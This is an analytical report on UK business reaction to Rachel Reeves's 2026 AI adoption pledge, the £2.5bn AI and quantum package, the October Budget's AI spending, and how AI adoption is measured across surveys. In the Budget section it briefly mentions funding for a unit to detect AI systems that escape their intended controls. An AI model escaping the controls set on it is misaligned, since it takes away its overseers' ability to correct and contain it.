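# Business reaction to Rachel Reeves's AI growth plan and the gaps in its delivery

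## What Reeves pledged on AI and what followed

On 17 March 2026, Rachel Reeves gave the annual Mais lecture on economic policy at Bayes Business School in London for the second time. She was then Chancellor of the Exchequer (the UK's finance minister) in Keir Starmer's Labour government. She said she wanted Britain to have the fastest AI adoption in the G7 (the UK, the United States, Canada, Japan, Germany, France and Italy). AI adoption means firms and public bodies using AI in their ordinary work, rather than building it. The government announced £2.5bn for AI and quantum computing the same day.

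Most of the £2.5bn was not for meeting the adoption pledge, although the official news release, *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic ‘big choices’*, could easily suggest that it was by putting the two in a single sentence. By the next Budget, in October, the UK had a new Chancellor and a new Prime Minister.

### Why AI was one of three "big choices"

In *Mais Lecture 2026*, Reeves (2026) started from productivity, meaning output per hour worked. She argued that UK productivity growth has slowed more sharply since the 2008 financial crisis than that of any other G7 economy, mainly because of low investment. For most of the past three decades, the UK has ranked last in the G7 for combined public and private investment, which leaves British workers with poorer equipment, software and transport than workers elsewhere.

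Reeves blamed the low investment on three policy failures. She said governments had left markets to themselves while adding many rules that made it easier to obstruct projects than to start them. They had let growth concentrate in a few places. And after 2010 they had cut spending just when borrowing was cheap, then taken the country out of the European Union. Her remedy was what she called an active and strategic state, which would pick the sectors it wanted to grow and invest in them alongside business.

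From this she drew three "big choices" for the coming decade: regional growth, AI and innovation, and closer ties with the EU. She said that raising productivity in the city regions of northern England to the national average would make the economy £40bn bigger, and she cited recent studies that put the cost of Brexit as high as 8% of GDP. She gave no such figure for AI in the lecture, but argued that it could raise productivity in every industry and also speed up research itself. She added that Britain was starting from a strong position, since its AI start-ups had raised £6bn in venture capital in 2025 and more than half that amount in under three months of 2026.

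The diagnosis has held up reasonably well, though the latest figures are better. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) recorded productivity growth above 2% in the previous year, and investment across the economy 6.9% higher than at the start of the Parliament in 2024. One good year does not reverse a slowdown that has lasted since 2008, but it makes any later improvement harder to attribute to AI.

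### The four parts of the strategy

Reeves set out her AI strategy in four parts, beginning with compute, the chips and machines that train and run AI. Her fairly modest aim was to have enough data centre capacity to protect sensitive data, withstand shocks from abroad and support British users. She said data centres were not an end in themselves.

Reeves next said Britain should compete where it is already strong, naming AI applications, chip design and cyber security. She conceded that the country could not own the whole chain of AI technology. Most of the lecture's concrete measures belong to this part. They included the Sovereign AI Unit, a government body that invests in British AI companies and gives them compute, and a promise to buy quantum computers from British makers. She also promised limits on non-compete clauses, which stop staff from leaving for a rival, and a law to let companies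 test AI products under temporarily changed rules.

The third part, adoption, centred on the G7 pledge, for which Reeves set no deadline or measure of success. In support, she mentioned a strategy for AI in science and some funding for adoption in AI Growth Zones, areas the government has designated for large data centres, with promises of faster grid connection and cheaper power. She also described uses in public services, such as medical diagnosis, lesson plans and paperwork for care workers, and promised a summit of business leaders later in the year.

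The last part, which Reeves called the most important, was to equip workers. The government hoped to give AI training to as many as ten million people, had committed £27m to help employers fill or create technology jobs, and had started AI scholarships at universities. Reeves announced one new body, an AI Economics Institute, to track AI's effect on productivity and jobs.

So the headline promise concerned adoption and the stated priority was workers, while the big sums of money went to companies that build technology.

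### Where the £2.5bn goes

The £2.5bn consisted of £500m for the Sovereign AI Unit and £2bn for quantum technologies, so 80% of the money was not for AI. Quantum computers use the behaviour of atomic and subatomic particles to solve certain problems much faster than ordinary machines can. In a written statement to Parliament as technology secretary, Kendall (2026) committed the UK to deploying large quantum computers by the early 2030s and cited an estimate from the consultancy Oxford Economics that they could raise UK productivity by up to 7% by 2045. That may be a good reason to buy them, but it has no bearing on how many British firms use AI in 2027.

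| Part of the £2.5bn | Amount | Period | First announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI Unit | £500m | 2026-27 to 2029-30 | June 2025 |
| Quantum research, skills and facilities | over £1bn | four years | by December 2025 |
| Purchases of quantum computers | up to £1bn | machines due by the early 2030s | March 2026 |

On the eve of the lecture, Schomberg (2026), in *UK’s Reeves to pledge 1 billion pounds for quantum procurement*, reported for Reuters that the government had already announced £1bn of the quantum money and that the AI fund dated from the previous year. Other sources support this. According to Digital Watch's *UK Government commits up to £2 billion to quantum technologies*, UKRI, the public body that funds research, confirmed the four-year quantum money in December 2025. The £500m AI fund goes back to the Spending Review of June 2025, which, according to Civil Service World's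 *Spending Review*, gave up to that sum to a new Sovereign AI Unit within a £2bn settlement for AI. This £2bn is separate from the £2bn for quantum. Highways Magazine reports that the settlement runs from 2026-27 to 2029-30 and also mentions plans for an AI adoption fund for the public sector.

About £1.5bn of the £2.5bn was therefore not new. The new money, up to £1bn, was for buying quantum computers, so the March package contained no new money for AI.

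The news release said that AI and quantum technologies "will receive" £2.5bn, but in a statement to Parliament Kendall promised "up to" £2bn for the quantum share. That share includes Reeves's pledge to buy from the first British companies that manage to make quantum computers at commercial scale, so the state may spend much less if none does.

The science department's press release, *UK’s "Quantum leap" to help beat disease, deliver high-paid jobs*, assigns over £500m of the other £1bn to quantum computing and over £400m to sensing, navigation, skills and infrastructure. It also lists £205m for sensing and navigation, £125m for networking, £90m for infrastructure and £20m for skills and commercialisation. These four add up to £440m, so they are probably a breakdown of the "over £400m", and adding up every line in the release would count that money twice. Some of the computing money may be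 older still, since the National Quantum Computing Centre's *UK government announces £670 m for quantum computing* dates from 2025, and neither of the March releases explains how that sum relates to the new one.

The £2.5bn figure is a poor measure of what changed on 17 March, but the announcement still had substance. A fund that has opened is more useful to a start-up than a commitment in a spending review, and a government can reasonably count both when it describes its plans.

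### From the lecture to the Budget

The main events between March and the end of October 2026 were these:

- 17 March: Reeves gives the Mais lecture.
- 8 June: Reeves speaks at the AI Adoption Summit.
- 14 July: Reeves gives the Chancellor's yearly speech to the City of London at Mansion House.
- Second half of July: Andy Burnham succeeds Starmer as Prime Minister, and John Healey becomes Chancellor.
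- 31 August: the government opens a £100m competition for British AI start-ups to work on public services.
- 24 October: the Treasury sets out most of the Budget's AI package.
- 28 October: Healey delivers the Budget.

The government came closest to working on the adoption pledge itself at the June summit. In *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit*, Reeves repeated the pledge and said adoption offered the biggest gains. She published adoption plans for individual industries, which business figures appointed as "AI champions" had drawn up. She also launched the AI Economics Institute and an advisory AI Growth Lab, in which regulators explain how existing rules apply to new AI products. She said legislation to allow temporary rule changes would follow in the autumn. Stan (2026), in *UK commits £1.3bn to AI hardware, skills, and justice reform*, reported a £200m adoption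 package that week and a £1.1bn plan for AI hardware, more than five times as much.

By mid-July, Reeves's emphasis on AI had shifted to sovereignty. In her Mansion House address, Reeves (2026), in *Rachel Reeves Mansion House 2026 speech*, restated the three big choices, but on AI she discussed the Sovereign AI Unit, quantum purchases and the hardware plan. She did not repeat the G7 pledge. She announced other publications but did not mention the AI adoption plan for financial services, which she had promised in June to publish at this event. The Treasury may have released it separately.

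She also spoke of the platform she was leaving for "the next Prime Minister", and the handover came soon afterwards. In the *Budget 2026 speech* on 28 October (Healey, 2026), the new Chancellor referred to the government's first 100 days, which, taken literally, puts its start at about 20 July. The leadership had changed but Labour remained in power, and Healey praised Reeves's fiscal discipline. The new team also kept using her machinery. Sovereign AI runs the August competition that the government announced in *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*. The competition is the nearest Sovereign AI has come to paying for adoption, because the start-ups are to work on problems such as NHS waiting lists.

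### What the October Budget paid for

Healey had less fiscal room than Reeves had expected to leave him. War in the Middle East had pushed up oil and gas prices and government borrowing costs, and he told MPs that debt interest would cost £14bn more this year. He still funded an AI package, which the Treasury put at more than £600m on 24 October. Koopman (2026) reported for City AM in *Budget 2026* that the figure had passed £700m by Budget day, partly because of a new unit to detect and respond to AI systems that escape their intended controls.

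| Purpose | What the money is for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Biosecurity, £165m; AI Security Institute, £120m; centre to find software vulnerabilities, £70m; National Cyber Shield, £60m; National Agentic Security Unit, £40m; cyber security in public services, £24m | £479m |
| British AI companies and chips | Sovereign AI Fund, £60m; its research procurement scheme, £60m; chip design academy, £18m | £138m |
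| Local use of AI | Partnerships with mayoral authorities | £30m |
| Study of AI's economic effects | AI Economics Institute, £23m over three years; research on AI and jobs, £10m a year | £23m, plus £10m a year |

The security items come from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), except the last two, which come from Koopman. Most of the other items are in Stan's *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (2026). The items add up to £670m, excluding the £10m a year for research, so a total above £700m must include roughly three years of that research money or some other, smaller items.

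Just over two thirds of the money went to security. The proportion was much the same before the Budget-day additions. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) lists £415m for four security programmes out of a total of £621m. The classification is a little rough, since £25m of the Cyber Shield money is a challenge fund for British companies, but moving it to the companies' row would barely change the split.

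The clearest spending on adoption is the £30m for partnerships with mayoral authorities, about 4% of the package. The £60m research procurement scheme might also count, since it makes the state a customer for British AI. Including it brings the share to 13%. Either total is smaller than June's £200m.

The Treasury would reply that security itself promotes adoption, because firms and public bodies will use AI more readily if they trust their systems to withstand attack. This argument works for the cyber measures. In the week before the announcement, as Stan noted, software flaws had forced government websites across Europe offline, and a hospital that has just been through such a week may well put off its next AI project. The argument is much weaker for the largest single item, the £165m biosecurity programme, which aims to detect biological threats and develop treatments. That may be money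 well spent, but it is a poor way to get more firms using AI.

Worry about jobs also shaped the package. Days earlier, Barclays had announced 5,000 job cuts in an efficiency drive involving AI. *Healey vows AI will not 'leave workers behind' in £600m Budget package* (Koopman, 2026) described a Chancellor keen to reassure employees. The £10m a year for research on AI and employment partly addresses that worry, but it does not fund retraining. Larger sums for adoption or skills would most naturally come in the next spending review, which Healey has promised for 2027.

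## How business groups and companies responded

Most businesses liked the plan Reeves set out in March but doubted whether firms would have the skills, power, money and clear rules to carry it out. City AM, a London business newspaper, put that doubt in a headline. Its report draws on fewer people than the headline suggests, and one of its main warnings was originally about something else.

### The five people City AM quoted

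City AM's *Reeves AI push risks outpacing delivery, industry warns* quotes five people from the technology industry. One is Richard Thompson, chief executive of ANS, which helps organisations move their work onto digital systems. He said the funding "signals serious intent", but that any growth would depend on how well organisations adopted AI and extended it across their work. He thought adopting it quickly without the right foundations carried real risks, so the government should match the money with skills, infrastructure and guidance.

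Neil Sawyer, who runs HP's business in Northern Europe, was more positive, calling the focus on adoption "a welcome signal". He thought AI could become one of the strongest drivers of growth in the coming decade if workers get suitable tools and training. City AM supported this argument with research by the company UnlikelyAI, which found that employees spend almost as long checking AI's output as using the tools.

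Barney Hussey-Yeo, who heads Cleo, a financial technology company valued at over a billion dollars, was the least impressed. He said AI investment and closer ties with the EU would not be enough to keep technology companies in the UK. Britain has plenty of ideas, talent and early-stage money, he argued, but founders look abroad when they are ready to list their companies on a stock exchange. He wanted venture capital, pension funds, public funding and listing rules to favour companies that are trying to grow.

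The other two, Vinous Ali and Antony Walker, spoke jointly. Ali is deputy executive director of Startup Coalition, which lobbies for start-ups, and Walker is deputy chief executive of techUK, the technology industry's trade association. City AM quoted them as saying the UK needed a "pro-innovation framework" at least as good as its competitors'. City AM added that the United States, Japan and parts of the EU already had clearer or more permissive frameworks for AI development, while the UK had not settled on an approach.

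Ali and Walker's regulatory warning was much narrower than City AM made it look, and it was not a reaction to the growth plan. It comes from their City AM opinion piece, *The world is not waiting for Britain on AI*, which calls for a framework for AI and copyright. They timed the piece to a government update to Parliament on that subject, and they mention neither Reeves nor her lecture. Their foreign comparisons are also about copyright. The EU, for instance, lets developers copy protected text and data for analysis unless the owner opts out. The broader complaint about unsettled rules may still be right, but it needs other evidence.

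City AM also wrote its report before Reeves gave the lecture, which it describes in the future tense. The Treasury had released extracts in advance, which City AM had already covered in *Reeves vows UK will ‘beat G7 at AI adoption’*. Thompson, Sawyer and Hussey-Yeo were therefore probably responding to the headline pledge and the £2.5bn rather than the full speech. In the speech, Reeves spoke about some of what they wanted, including training up to ten million people and changing the listing rules.

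All five people work for technology companies or for bodies that represent them, and none runs the kind of shop, law firm or factory that would have to do most of the adopting. Their requests also tend to suit them. ANS earns money from helping organisations adopt technology, HP sells the tools that Sawyer wants workers to have, and Cleo is the kind of company that would gain from better listing terms. That doesn't make them wrong, because a supplier who watches customers struggle with a product every week is a decent witness to why they struggle.

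A few quotations can show that informed people take a complaint seriously, but not how many firms share it or whether those firms would rank it first. The business groups and a poll from the same week are better evidence on both points.

### Where the energy warning came from

None of the five mentioned energy, though Thompson's "infrastructure" might include it. City AM had raised the problem of energy supply two months earlier in *‘Ambition and delivery are not aligned’* (2026), a report on the first anniversary of the government's 50-point AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025. The title adapts a remark by Ben Pritchard, chief executive of AVK, which supplies power systems to data centres. Pritchard said that limits on available power were the main thing holding back growth.

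City AM reported that developers routinely waited eight to ten years for a grid connection, particularly around London and the South East. Of the four AI Growth Zones announced by then, only one had begun preparing the ground. Pritchard also has an interest, since his company sells a way around the wait for a grid connection.

On the day of the lecture, energy was one of the most common demands from the business groups, and most of them were worried about its price. Pritchard was worried about getting a grid connection at all, which matters mainly to people who build data centres. A furniture maker does not need a new connection to start using AI for its invoices, but it may well put off buying the software if its electricity bill takes up the money.

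Make UK (2026), which represents manufacturers, made the complaint most forcefully. Its chief executive, Stephen Phipson, welcomed Reeves's commitments but said the overwhelming priority was to lower energy prices and secure the oil supply. He thought Britain would continue to face the loss of key industries unless prices fell. Make UK also noted that the lecture offered little new detail in some areas.

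Walker responded to the lecture in techUK's *Chancellor chooses tech for growth in her second Mais Lecture* (2026). He called the plan a significant step forward and praised its ambition and practical focus. He also asked for an energy policy better aligned with the government's technology ambitions and a practical approach to AI and copyright. City AM's report did not mention the energy request.

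### What the general business groups asked for

The CBI (2026), which speaks for businesses across the economy, explained why firms that welcome AI may not adopt it. John Foster, its chief policy and campaigns officer, said firms wanted to seize opportunities for growth but "lack the headroom to invest in skills, trade support, and technology". Adopting AI costs money at the start and pays back later, if at all, so a firm whose costs are rising will often wait. Foster asked for help with energy costs, regulation, employment rights and tax, then added that "the ambition is there, now is the time for delivery".

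The CBI had already made this case in more detail. In June 2025 the government launched an industrial strategy that favours eight sectors, including digital technology. The CBI's *A Modern Industrial Strategy*, a review of the strategy's first six months, praised the choice of sectors and the promised capital but reported that flagship schemes were still at the design stage. It singled out a scheme to cut industry's energy costs, which would not start until 2027.

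The CBI's most relevant finding on AI is about technology adoption. The government had published a review of the barriers, but the CBI saw "little tangible progress" on helping businesses that were struggling to adopt new technologies. It also asked how ministers would know whether any rise in productivity came from their policies. This is good evidence that the delivery problem predated the Mais lecture, though the CBI is not neutral, because it campaigns for lower business costs. Its review also commended early progress on AI skills, a programme in which the CBI is a partner.

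The other groups sounded similar, with differences of emphasis:

- The British Chambers of Commerce was the most enthusiastic about the G7 pledge. Its director general, Shevaun Haviland, said the ambition "should also be applauded", according to Edinburgh Chamber of Commerce's *Chancellor ‘Backing The Right Horses’* (2026), but she added that firms needed concrete steps on delivery.
- At the IoD, the Institute of Directors, Erin Young warned against treating AI as a universal solution to weak productivity. She said small firms found the existing support for adopting technology hard to navigate, and too small to offset the risks and costs. She also described policy on technology, finance, energy and skills as fragmented.
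- The Federation of Small Businesses had made its case two weeks earlier, after Reeves's Spring Statement on the public finances. OT (2026), a news service for optometrists, reported its view that the statement had done little about the "cost stack" facing the UK's 5.7 million small businesses and self-employed people.

Young's criticism is the most relevant to the adoption pledge. Small firms seldom have anyone whose job is to choose software, so a support scheme that takes days to understand takes staff away from other work before it gives the firm any help.

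Larger companies were more straightforwardly supportive. In *Britain sets its sights on an AI-led economy*, Ferncombe collected comments on the planned AI Adoption Summit from the accounting software company Sage, the telecoms company BT and the consultancy Accenture. All three welcomed the summit and mentioned skills. Steve Hare of Sage added that smaller businesses would also need trusted data and the right infrastructure. In the trade press article *UK unveils GBP £2.5bn push for AI & quantum growth*, Williams (2026) wrote that the technology sector saw the package as a sign of long-term intent.

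### What firms outside the technology industry told pollsters

The best evidence on ordinary firms comes from a poll that techUK published the day before the lecture. The polling company Public First (2026) surveyed 531 business decision-makers online, 256 of them at firms outside the technology industry. The survey ran from 24 February to 8 March (Bezalel, 2026, *New polling for TechUK*), so everyone had answered before Reeves spoke.

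In its response to the lecture, techUK highlighted two of the results for firms outside technology: 85% agreed that the digital sector plays a significant role in UK growth, and 62% regarded adopting AI and similar technologies as a key priority. The first figure is accurate but not very informative, because a firm can agree that a sector matters to the economy without committing to anything.

The second figure is more of a problem. In the full report, Public First describes the 62% as firms reporting growing interest in adopting technology, but a firm's interest can grow while other things remain more important to it. The better measure of priority is a question about ambitions for the next five years, where 27% of these firms named adopting new technologies such as AI. That is a respectable share, since only about 40% named growth, the most common answer.

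techUK's *Business community has low confidence in the UK government's growth agenda* (2026) reported that 95% of firms outside technology, and 84% within it, were unconvinced that growth was a top priority for the government. These figures count every firm that did not say growth had actually been the top priority since Labour took office, including any that thought it had come a close second.

The results that techUK did not stress in its response to the lecture are more useful. Public First asked what businesses wanted from the government over the next five years, and these were the most common answers:

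| Request to the government | Firms outside technology | Technology firms |
|---|---|---|
| Lower business taxes | 52% | 40% |
| Lower energy costs | 46% | 37% |
| More AI training programmes | 27% | 35% |
| Simpler rules on new technologies | 27% | 30% |

Only 256 respondents were outside technology, so each figure in that column could be off by about six percentage points even if the sample were random. People who answer online business surveys are not a random sample. Still, the gap between 46% and 27% is too large for sampling error alone to explain. Firms that would have to adopt AI cared more about their costs than about training or rules, and technology firms were keener on AI training than the firms whose staff would receive it.

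This suggests that City AM's sample was predictably skewed. Its interviewees spoke about skills, guidance and capital, while the typical firm in the poll would have started with its tax and energy bills. The barriers to adoption also suggest that most firms would not have put skills first. A third of firms outside technology named high upfront costs, 31% named data security and privacy, and a quarter were unsure that the investment would pay off. Training still matters, since poor training may be one reason why the returns look uncertain.

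### Think tanks and the press

Independent commentators were more positive about the plan's direction than its details. In *The Good, the Bad and the Unrealistic*, Wilkes, of the Institute for Government think tank, found the AI plan ambitious and fairly complete but thought it was too early for a verdict. He complained that Labour had at times been too fond of new institutions, and pointed out that setting up an institute or fund does not ensure that it achieves its purpose. This objection fits the March announcements, which included an AI Economics Institute and a summit.

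Wilkes also thought it unrealistic to promise that everyone would share in AI's gains, and compared this to a Labour politician in the early 2000s promising the same about the internet. He worried that a government that tries to shield people from every disruption will slow the change it wants. The business groups had almost the opposite complaint, since they wanted the state to do more to help firms adopt AI.

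At the Resolution Foundation, which studies living standards, Hale (2026) judged in *Growth Mais-day* that the promise of the fastest AI adoption in the G7 was neither clear nor realistic, given how far ahead the United States already was. She supported the wider focus on spreading new technology, but noted that although Reeves had blamed weak growth on low investment, the lecture offered little new on raising private investment and almost nothing on tax. At the accountancy firm MHA, Mitchell (2026), in *The Mais Lecture*, agreed that the diagnosis was sound and asked whether the plan becomes "delivery or remains doctrine".

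The most hostile response, The Spectator Australia's *Does Rachel Reeves know anything about AI?* (2026), questioned the need for £2.5bn of public funds. It argued that private investors were already investing heavily in AI, so lower taxes and lighter employment law might do more good. It added that AI needs cheap and reliable energy as much as the chemicals industry does, and that Britain was on course to have neither industry.

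The premise about capital is largely correct. According to City AM, leading British AI firms had raised £20.2bn by January 2026, only about 2% of it from the government. City AM took the small government share as a sign that public backing was too thin, and compared Britain unfavourably with France. The figure does not settle whether that is right, but it does show that AI companies can raise money without much help from the state, which counts against a general shortage of capital. Hussey-Yeo had conceded that early-stage capital was available and complained about what happens later.

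The argument is weaker against the rest of the package. Most of the £2.5bn was for quantum technology, and promising to buy machines that nobody yet makes at commercial scale differs from giving a grant to a well-funded start-up. Plentiful capital for AI companies also does not help a small manufacturer that cannot afford the upfront cost of using their products. Helping such firms with that cost was probably the best way for public money to increase adoption, but the March package did not do this.

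### How the government answered

Reeves had already addressed the Spectator's argument in the extracts that City AM published in advance. She said that leaving AI to the market alone would let "a super-wealthy few" determine the balance of risk and reward. Her case for public money was about who controls the technology, so a surplus of private capital does not refute it. But it is a case for owning stakes in British AI companies, and it does not give a dentist or a haulage firm a new reason to adopt AI.

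In the lecture, Reeves did address the kind of complaint Hussey-Yeo had made about growth capital. Hale noted that she covered pensions, savings accounts, listing rules and tax incentives, though mostly by describing existing reforms and promising more. The government responded on guidance in June with the advisory AI Growth Lab and the adoption plans for individual industries.

The government had made less progress on energy. *The Industrial Strategy* (2026), published by the trade association techUK on 23 June, reviewed the first year of the government's plan for digital technology, which has more than 50 commitments. It found early progress broadly encouraging, "with the notable exception of electricity support for digital infrastructure". This is fairly strong evidence, because techUK had warmly praised the March plan and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its failings. Starmer had announced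 his resignation on 22 June, and techUK asked above all for stable policy.

### Reactions to the October Budget

By the time Healey delivered his first Budget, the debate was less about adoption. Callegari (2026), in *Autumn Budget 2026*, reported that technology and business leaders welcomed the money for AI security and the measures for founders, but were concerned about gaps in regulation, access to finance and the complexity of the tax system.

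The complaint about a lack of guidance had changed least. Nik Kairinos, chief executive of RAIDS AI, was encouraged by the half a billion pounds for safety and security, but said that governance had not kept pace with businesses' adoption of AI. He wanted clear guidelines on matters such as audit trails and human oversight. Tarek Nseir, co-founder of the AI company Valliance, made a similar point to Koopman. Thompson had asked for guidance in March, when the main concern was using AI effectively. By October, firms were also allowing AI systems to act on their own, which made unclear responsibilities more dangerous.

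This sample has the same weakness as City AM's in March. Callegari also quoted the head of a facial recognition company, who called the absence of facial recognition from the Budget "a glaring oversight". Few firms outside that industry seem likely to agree.

Energy costs also remained a concern. The CBI's requests before the Budget, listed in its *Autumn Budget analysis 2026* (2026), included taking the cost of past government policies off business electricity bills, raising the wage at which employers start paying national insurance (a payroll tax), and reforming business rates (the tax on commercial property). None of these is an AI policy, but together they are close to what Foster had asked for in March and to what firms had told Public First. Healey promised faster grid connections for data centres. The day after the Budget, Koopman (2026), in *Healey’s grid pledge faces test as data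 centre pipeline stalls*, reported that projects were getting stuck in the planning system instead, so a quicker connection would not be enough to get them built.

Entrepreneurs were also unhappy. Koopman (2026) reported in *Healey’s startup adviser quits ahead of Budget over 'sideshow' treatment of entrepreneurs* that the Treasury's adviser on entrepreneurship stepped down three days before the Budget, accusing ministers of treating innovative companies as a "sideshow". The resignation carries more weight than criticism from another founder, because the adviser had seen the policy being made and gave up a position.

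The most prominent new complaint was about dependence on foreign technology. UKAI, a trade body for more than 270 AI businesses, told Healey that Britain risked becoming a "vassal state" that relied on other countries for its AI models and computing. Its chief executive, Tim Flagg, welcomed the Sovereign AI Fund and the AI hardware plan but said that "nothing joins them together" (Koopman, 2026, *Tech bosses warn chancellor UK risks surrendering to foreign AI giants*). A month earlier, technology bosses had asked for more than £20bn for British AI infrastructure (Koopman, 2026, *'Resilience or reliance'*).

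Both parts of Flagg's complaint resembled earlier remarks by Young, who had called policy fragmented in March and had also said that Britain should not merely deploy technology developed elsewhere. The complaint was now more urgent because UKAI could point to a recent Google Cloud failure that it said had disrupted banks, businesses and courts. UKAI's members would benefit if the government bought British, but the outage did show the harm that relying on a few suppliers can cause. It also showed a tension in the March plan, because the quickest way for a British firm to adopt AI is usually to buy it from the American companies on which UKAI fears the country already depends.

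## What "fastest AI adoption in the G7" would mean and where the UK stands

British firms are adopting AI quickly, but the United States was ahead of the UK in both of the recent surveys that asked people in several G7 countries the same questions. Whether this counts against the pledge depends on what "fastest" means. Neither Reeves in March nor Kendall at the adoption summit in June defined it.

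### How ministers described the goal

According to MLex's *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan three-quarters complete, tech minister says* (2026), Kendall announced the goal in a speech at Bloomberg in London on 28 January, seven weeks before Reeves took it up in her Mais lecture. Reeves spoke of the fastest "rate" of adoption. Read literally, that means how quickly adoption grows, so a country could rank first even if it started from a very low level.

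In June, Kendall seemed to interpret the goal differently. In *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit* (2026), she argued that the countries that gain most from a new technology are those that adopt it "the broadest and the deepest". She called the G7 goal "well within our grasp" but gave no figure or date for it. She repeated the ambition in her foreword to the UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026).

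Healey's team has said less about the G7 pledge. HM Treasury's introduction to the October package mentioned adoption but not the G7. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), published a few days later by the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, describes the aim in its introduction as embedding AI across the UK economy. Neither introduction withdraws the pledge, but they suggest that the new government is not eager to be judged by it.

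### Three ways to be fastest

Suppose three countries each count the firms that use AI at all and the firms that use it extensively. The numbers here are invented:

| Country | Firms using AI a year ago | Firms using AI now | Rise | Firms using AI extensively now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 44% | 4 points | 5% |
| B | 15% | 30% | 15 points | 3% |
| C | 20% | 25% | 5 points | 10% |

If country A has the largest share of AI users, B is adding users fastest, and C uses AI most extensively, all three governments could claim to lead on adoption. B could do so even if it had the fewest extensive users.

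Speed can be measured in percentage points or as proportional growth. A country that goes from 5% to 12% gains seven percentage points, fewer than B, but its share grows by 140%, compared with 100% for B. Proportional growth makes adoption look faster in countries that start near zero.

Depth probably matters most for the economy, but it is the hardest of the three to measure. Durham University's *Can the UK achieve the fastest AI adoption in the G7* (2026) argues that AI improves performance only where organisations can adapt it to their needs and redesign their work around it. Otherwise adoption stays "superficial, fragmented and uneven". The consultancy BCG similarly wants AI to spread across firms, sectors and regions.

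### How the official UK figure works

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) gets its figure from a voluntary fortnightly survey of businesses. The survey lists AI technologies, such as large language models (the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT) and image processing, and the ONS counts a firm as a user if it reports using any of them. In June 2026, about 35% of firms with ten or more employees reported using at least one, up from about 12% in September 2023.

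A builder whose office manager drafts emails with a chatbot therefore counts the same as a design studio that relies on AI. In June, the ONS added questions about how extensively firms use AI. Only 10% of AI-using firms with ten or more employees said they used it extensively, equivalent to 3% to 4% of all firms that size. The average AI-using firm had 1.6 of the listed technologies, only slightly more than 1.4 in 2023. The ONS treats the answers about extensive use as early indications because the question is new and many large firms were unsure.

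The survey also leaves out some industries, including agriculture, energy supply, public services, and finance and insurance. Finance and insurance was one of the two UK sectors with the highest adoption in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed senior executives, so leaving it out probably lowers the figure. The survey's response rate was low, at 26.7%, but more than 38,000 businesses answered. It covers many subjects besides AI, so AI enthusiasts have no obvious reason to be keener than others to fill it in.

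The ONS figures show no clear acceleration since the pledge. ONS's *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026) put AI use among firms of all sizes at about 25% in late December 2025, up 15 points in 27 months, or a little over three points every six months. By June 2026, 28% of firms with fewer than ten employees used AI. Most firms are that small, so the overall figure was probably 28% or 29%, a rise of three or four points in six months. The June figure came only three months after the speech, which is a short time for a speech to change what firms do.

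### Why UK surveys disagree

Other surveys of UK firms have produced very different results. Ingham's *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (2026) reports the headline result of the department's telephone survey of 3,503 businesses. The UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* gives a figure only for businesses that handle digitised data. IT Brief UK's *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (2026) covers a British Chambers of Commerce survey in which about 94% of respondents were small or medium-sized firms.

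| Survey | When | Firms covered | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government telephone survey | January to April 2026 | UK businesses | 32% |
| ONS | June 2026 | Ten or more employees | 35% |
| UK Business Data Survey | 2025 to 2026 | Those handling digitised data | 41% |
| British Chambers of Commerce | Published March 2026 | Mostly small and medium-sized | 54% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | November 2025 to January 2026 | Firms on a Bank of England panel | 71% |

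The 41% figure covers only businesses that handle digitised data, which make up about 86% of all businesses. If the rest do not use AI, roughly 35% of all businesses do, which is close to the ONS figure. The 71% figure is harder to reconcile. The ONS suggests that senior executives count any use of AI anywhere in their firm, while lower estimates tend to capture direct use by workers or use in particular parts of the business.

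The surveys also show different rates of growth. In the government's telephone survey, AI use doubled from 16% to 32% in a year. On the Bank of England panel, it rose from 61% in early 2025 to 71% the following winter, an increase of about a sixth over a slightly shorter period. The government's survey better supports a claim of rapid progress, but its interviews began ten weeks before the Mais lecture and ended five weeks after it, so Reeves's plan explains little or none of the doubling.

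The ONS found that 55% of employed and self-employed people use AI for work or education, well above the share of businesses that report using it. Some workers probably use chatbots on their own initiative, and their employers may not know or may not think it worth reporting.

### The gap between large and small firms

In June 2026, 49% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 28% of those with fewer than ten. The gap looks wider in the UK government's data survey, where 82% of large businesses that handle digitised data used AI, twice the share among businesses of all sizes that do so.

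Yotzov and colleagues found that, with other characteristics held constant, UK firms tended to use AI more if they had a larger workforce, higher productivity, higher wages or younger directors. A small firm that is productive and pays well may therefore be more likely to adopt AI than its size suggests.

Among firms that already use AI, the pattern reverses. According to the ONS, 17% of those with fewer than ten employees said they used it extensively, compared with 9% of the largest. This may be partly because one enthusiast in a firm of three is a third of the staff. These very small firms were also more likely to use AI to provide or personalise products and services, and about 31% did so.

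The size gap matters for the pledge because the usual headline figure counts firms, so a café counts as much as a supermarket chain. Weighting firms by employment can change the result a great deal. Yotzov and colleagues cite US figures for February 2024 in which 5% of businesses used AI, or 9% when weighted by employment. The cheapest way to raise the UK's headline share would be to persuade very small firms to try a free chatbot. That might help some of them, but it would be a poor way to meet a pledge that is supposed to be about growth.

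### Why official figures do not compare across countries

The wording of a survey question can change the measured rate of AI adoption fivefold. Until November 2025, the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services, which could exclude a firm that used it only for marketing or accounts. The EU's statistical survey asks about production and other purposes. Brookings' *Mind the gap* (2026), a summary of research on both surveys, reports that 7% of US firms and 4% of EU firms used AI for production in 2025. In the same EU survey, 20% of firms used AI for some purpose.

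Europe was behind the US on the matching question, although comparing the American 7% with the European 20% would suggest it was far ahead. The Census Bureau has since broadened its question, but the full paper, *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), argues that the new version probably still misses some use that the EU survey would catch.

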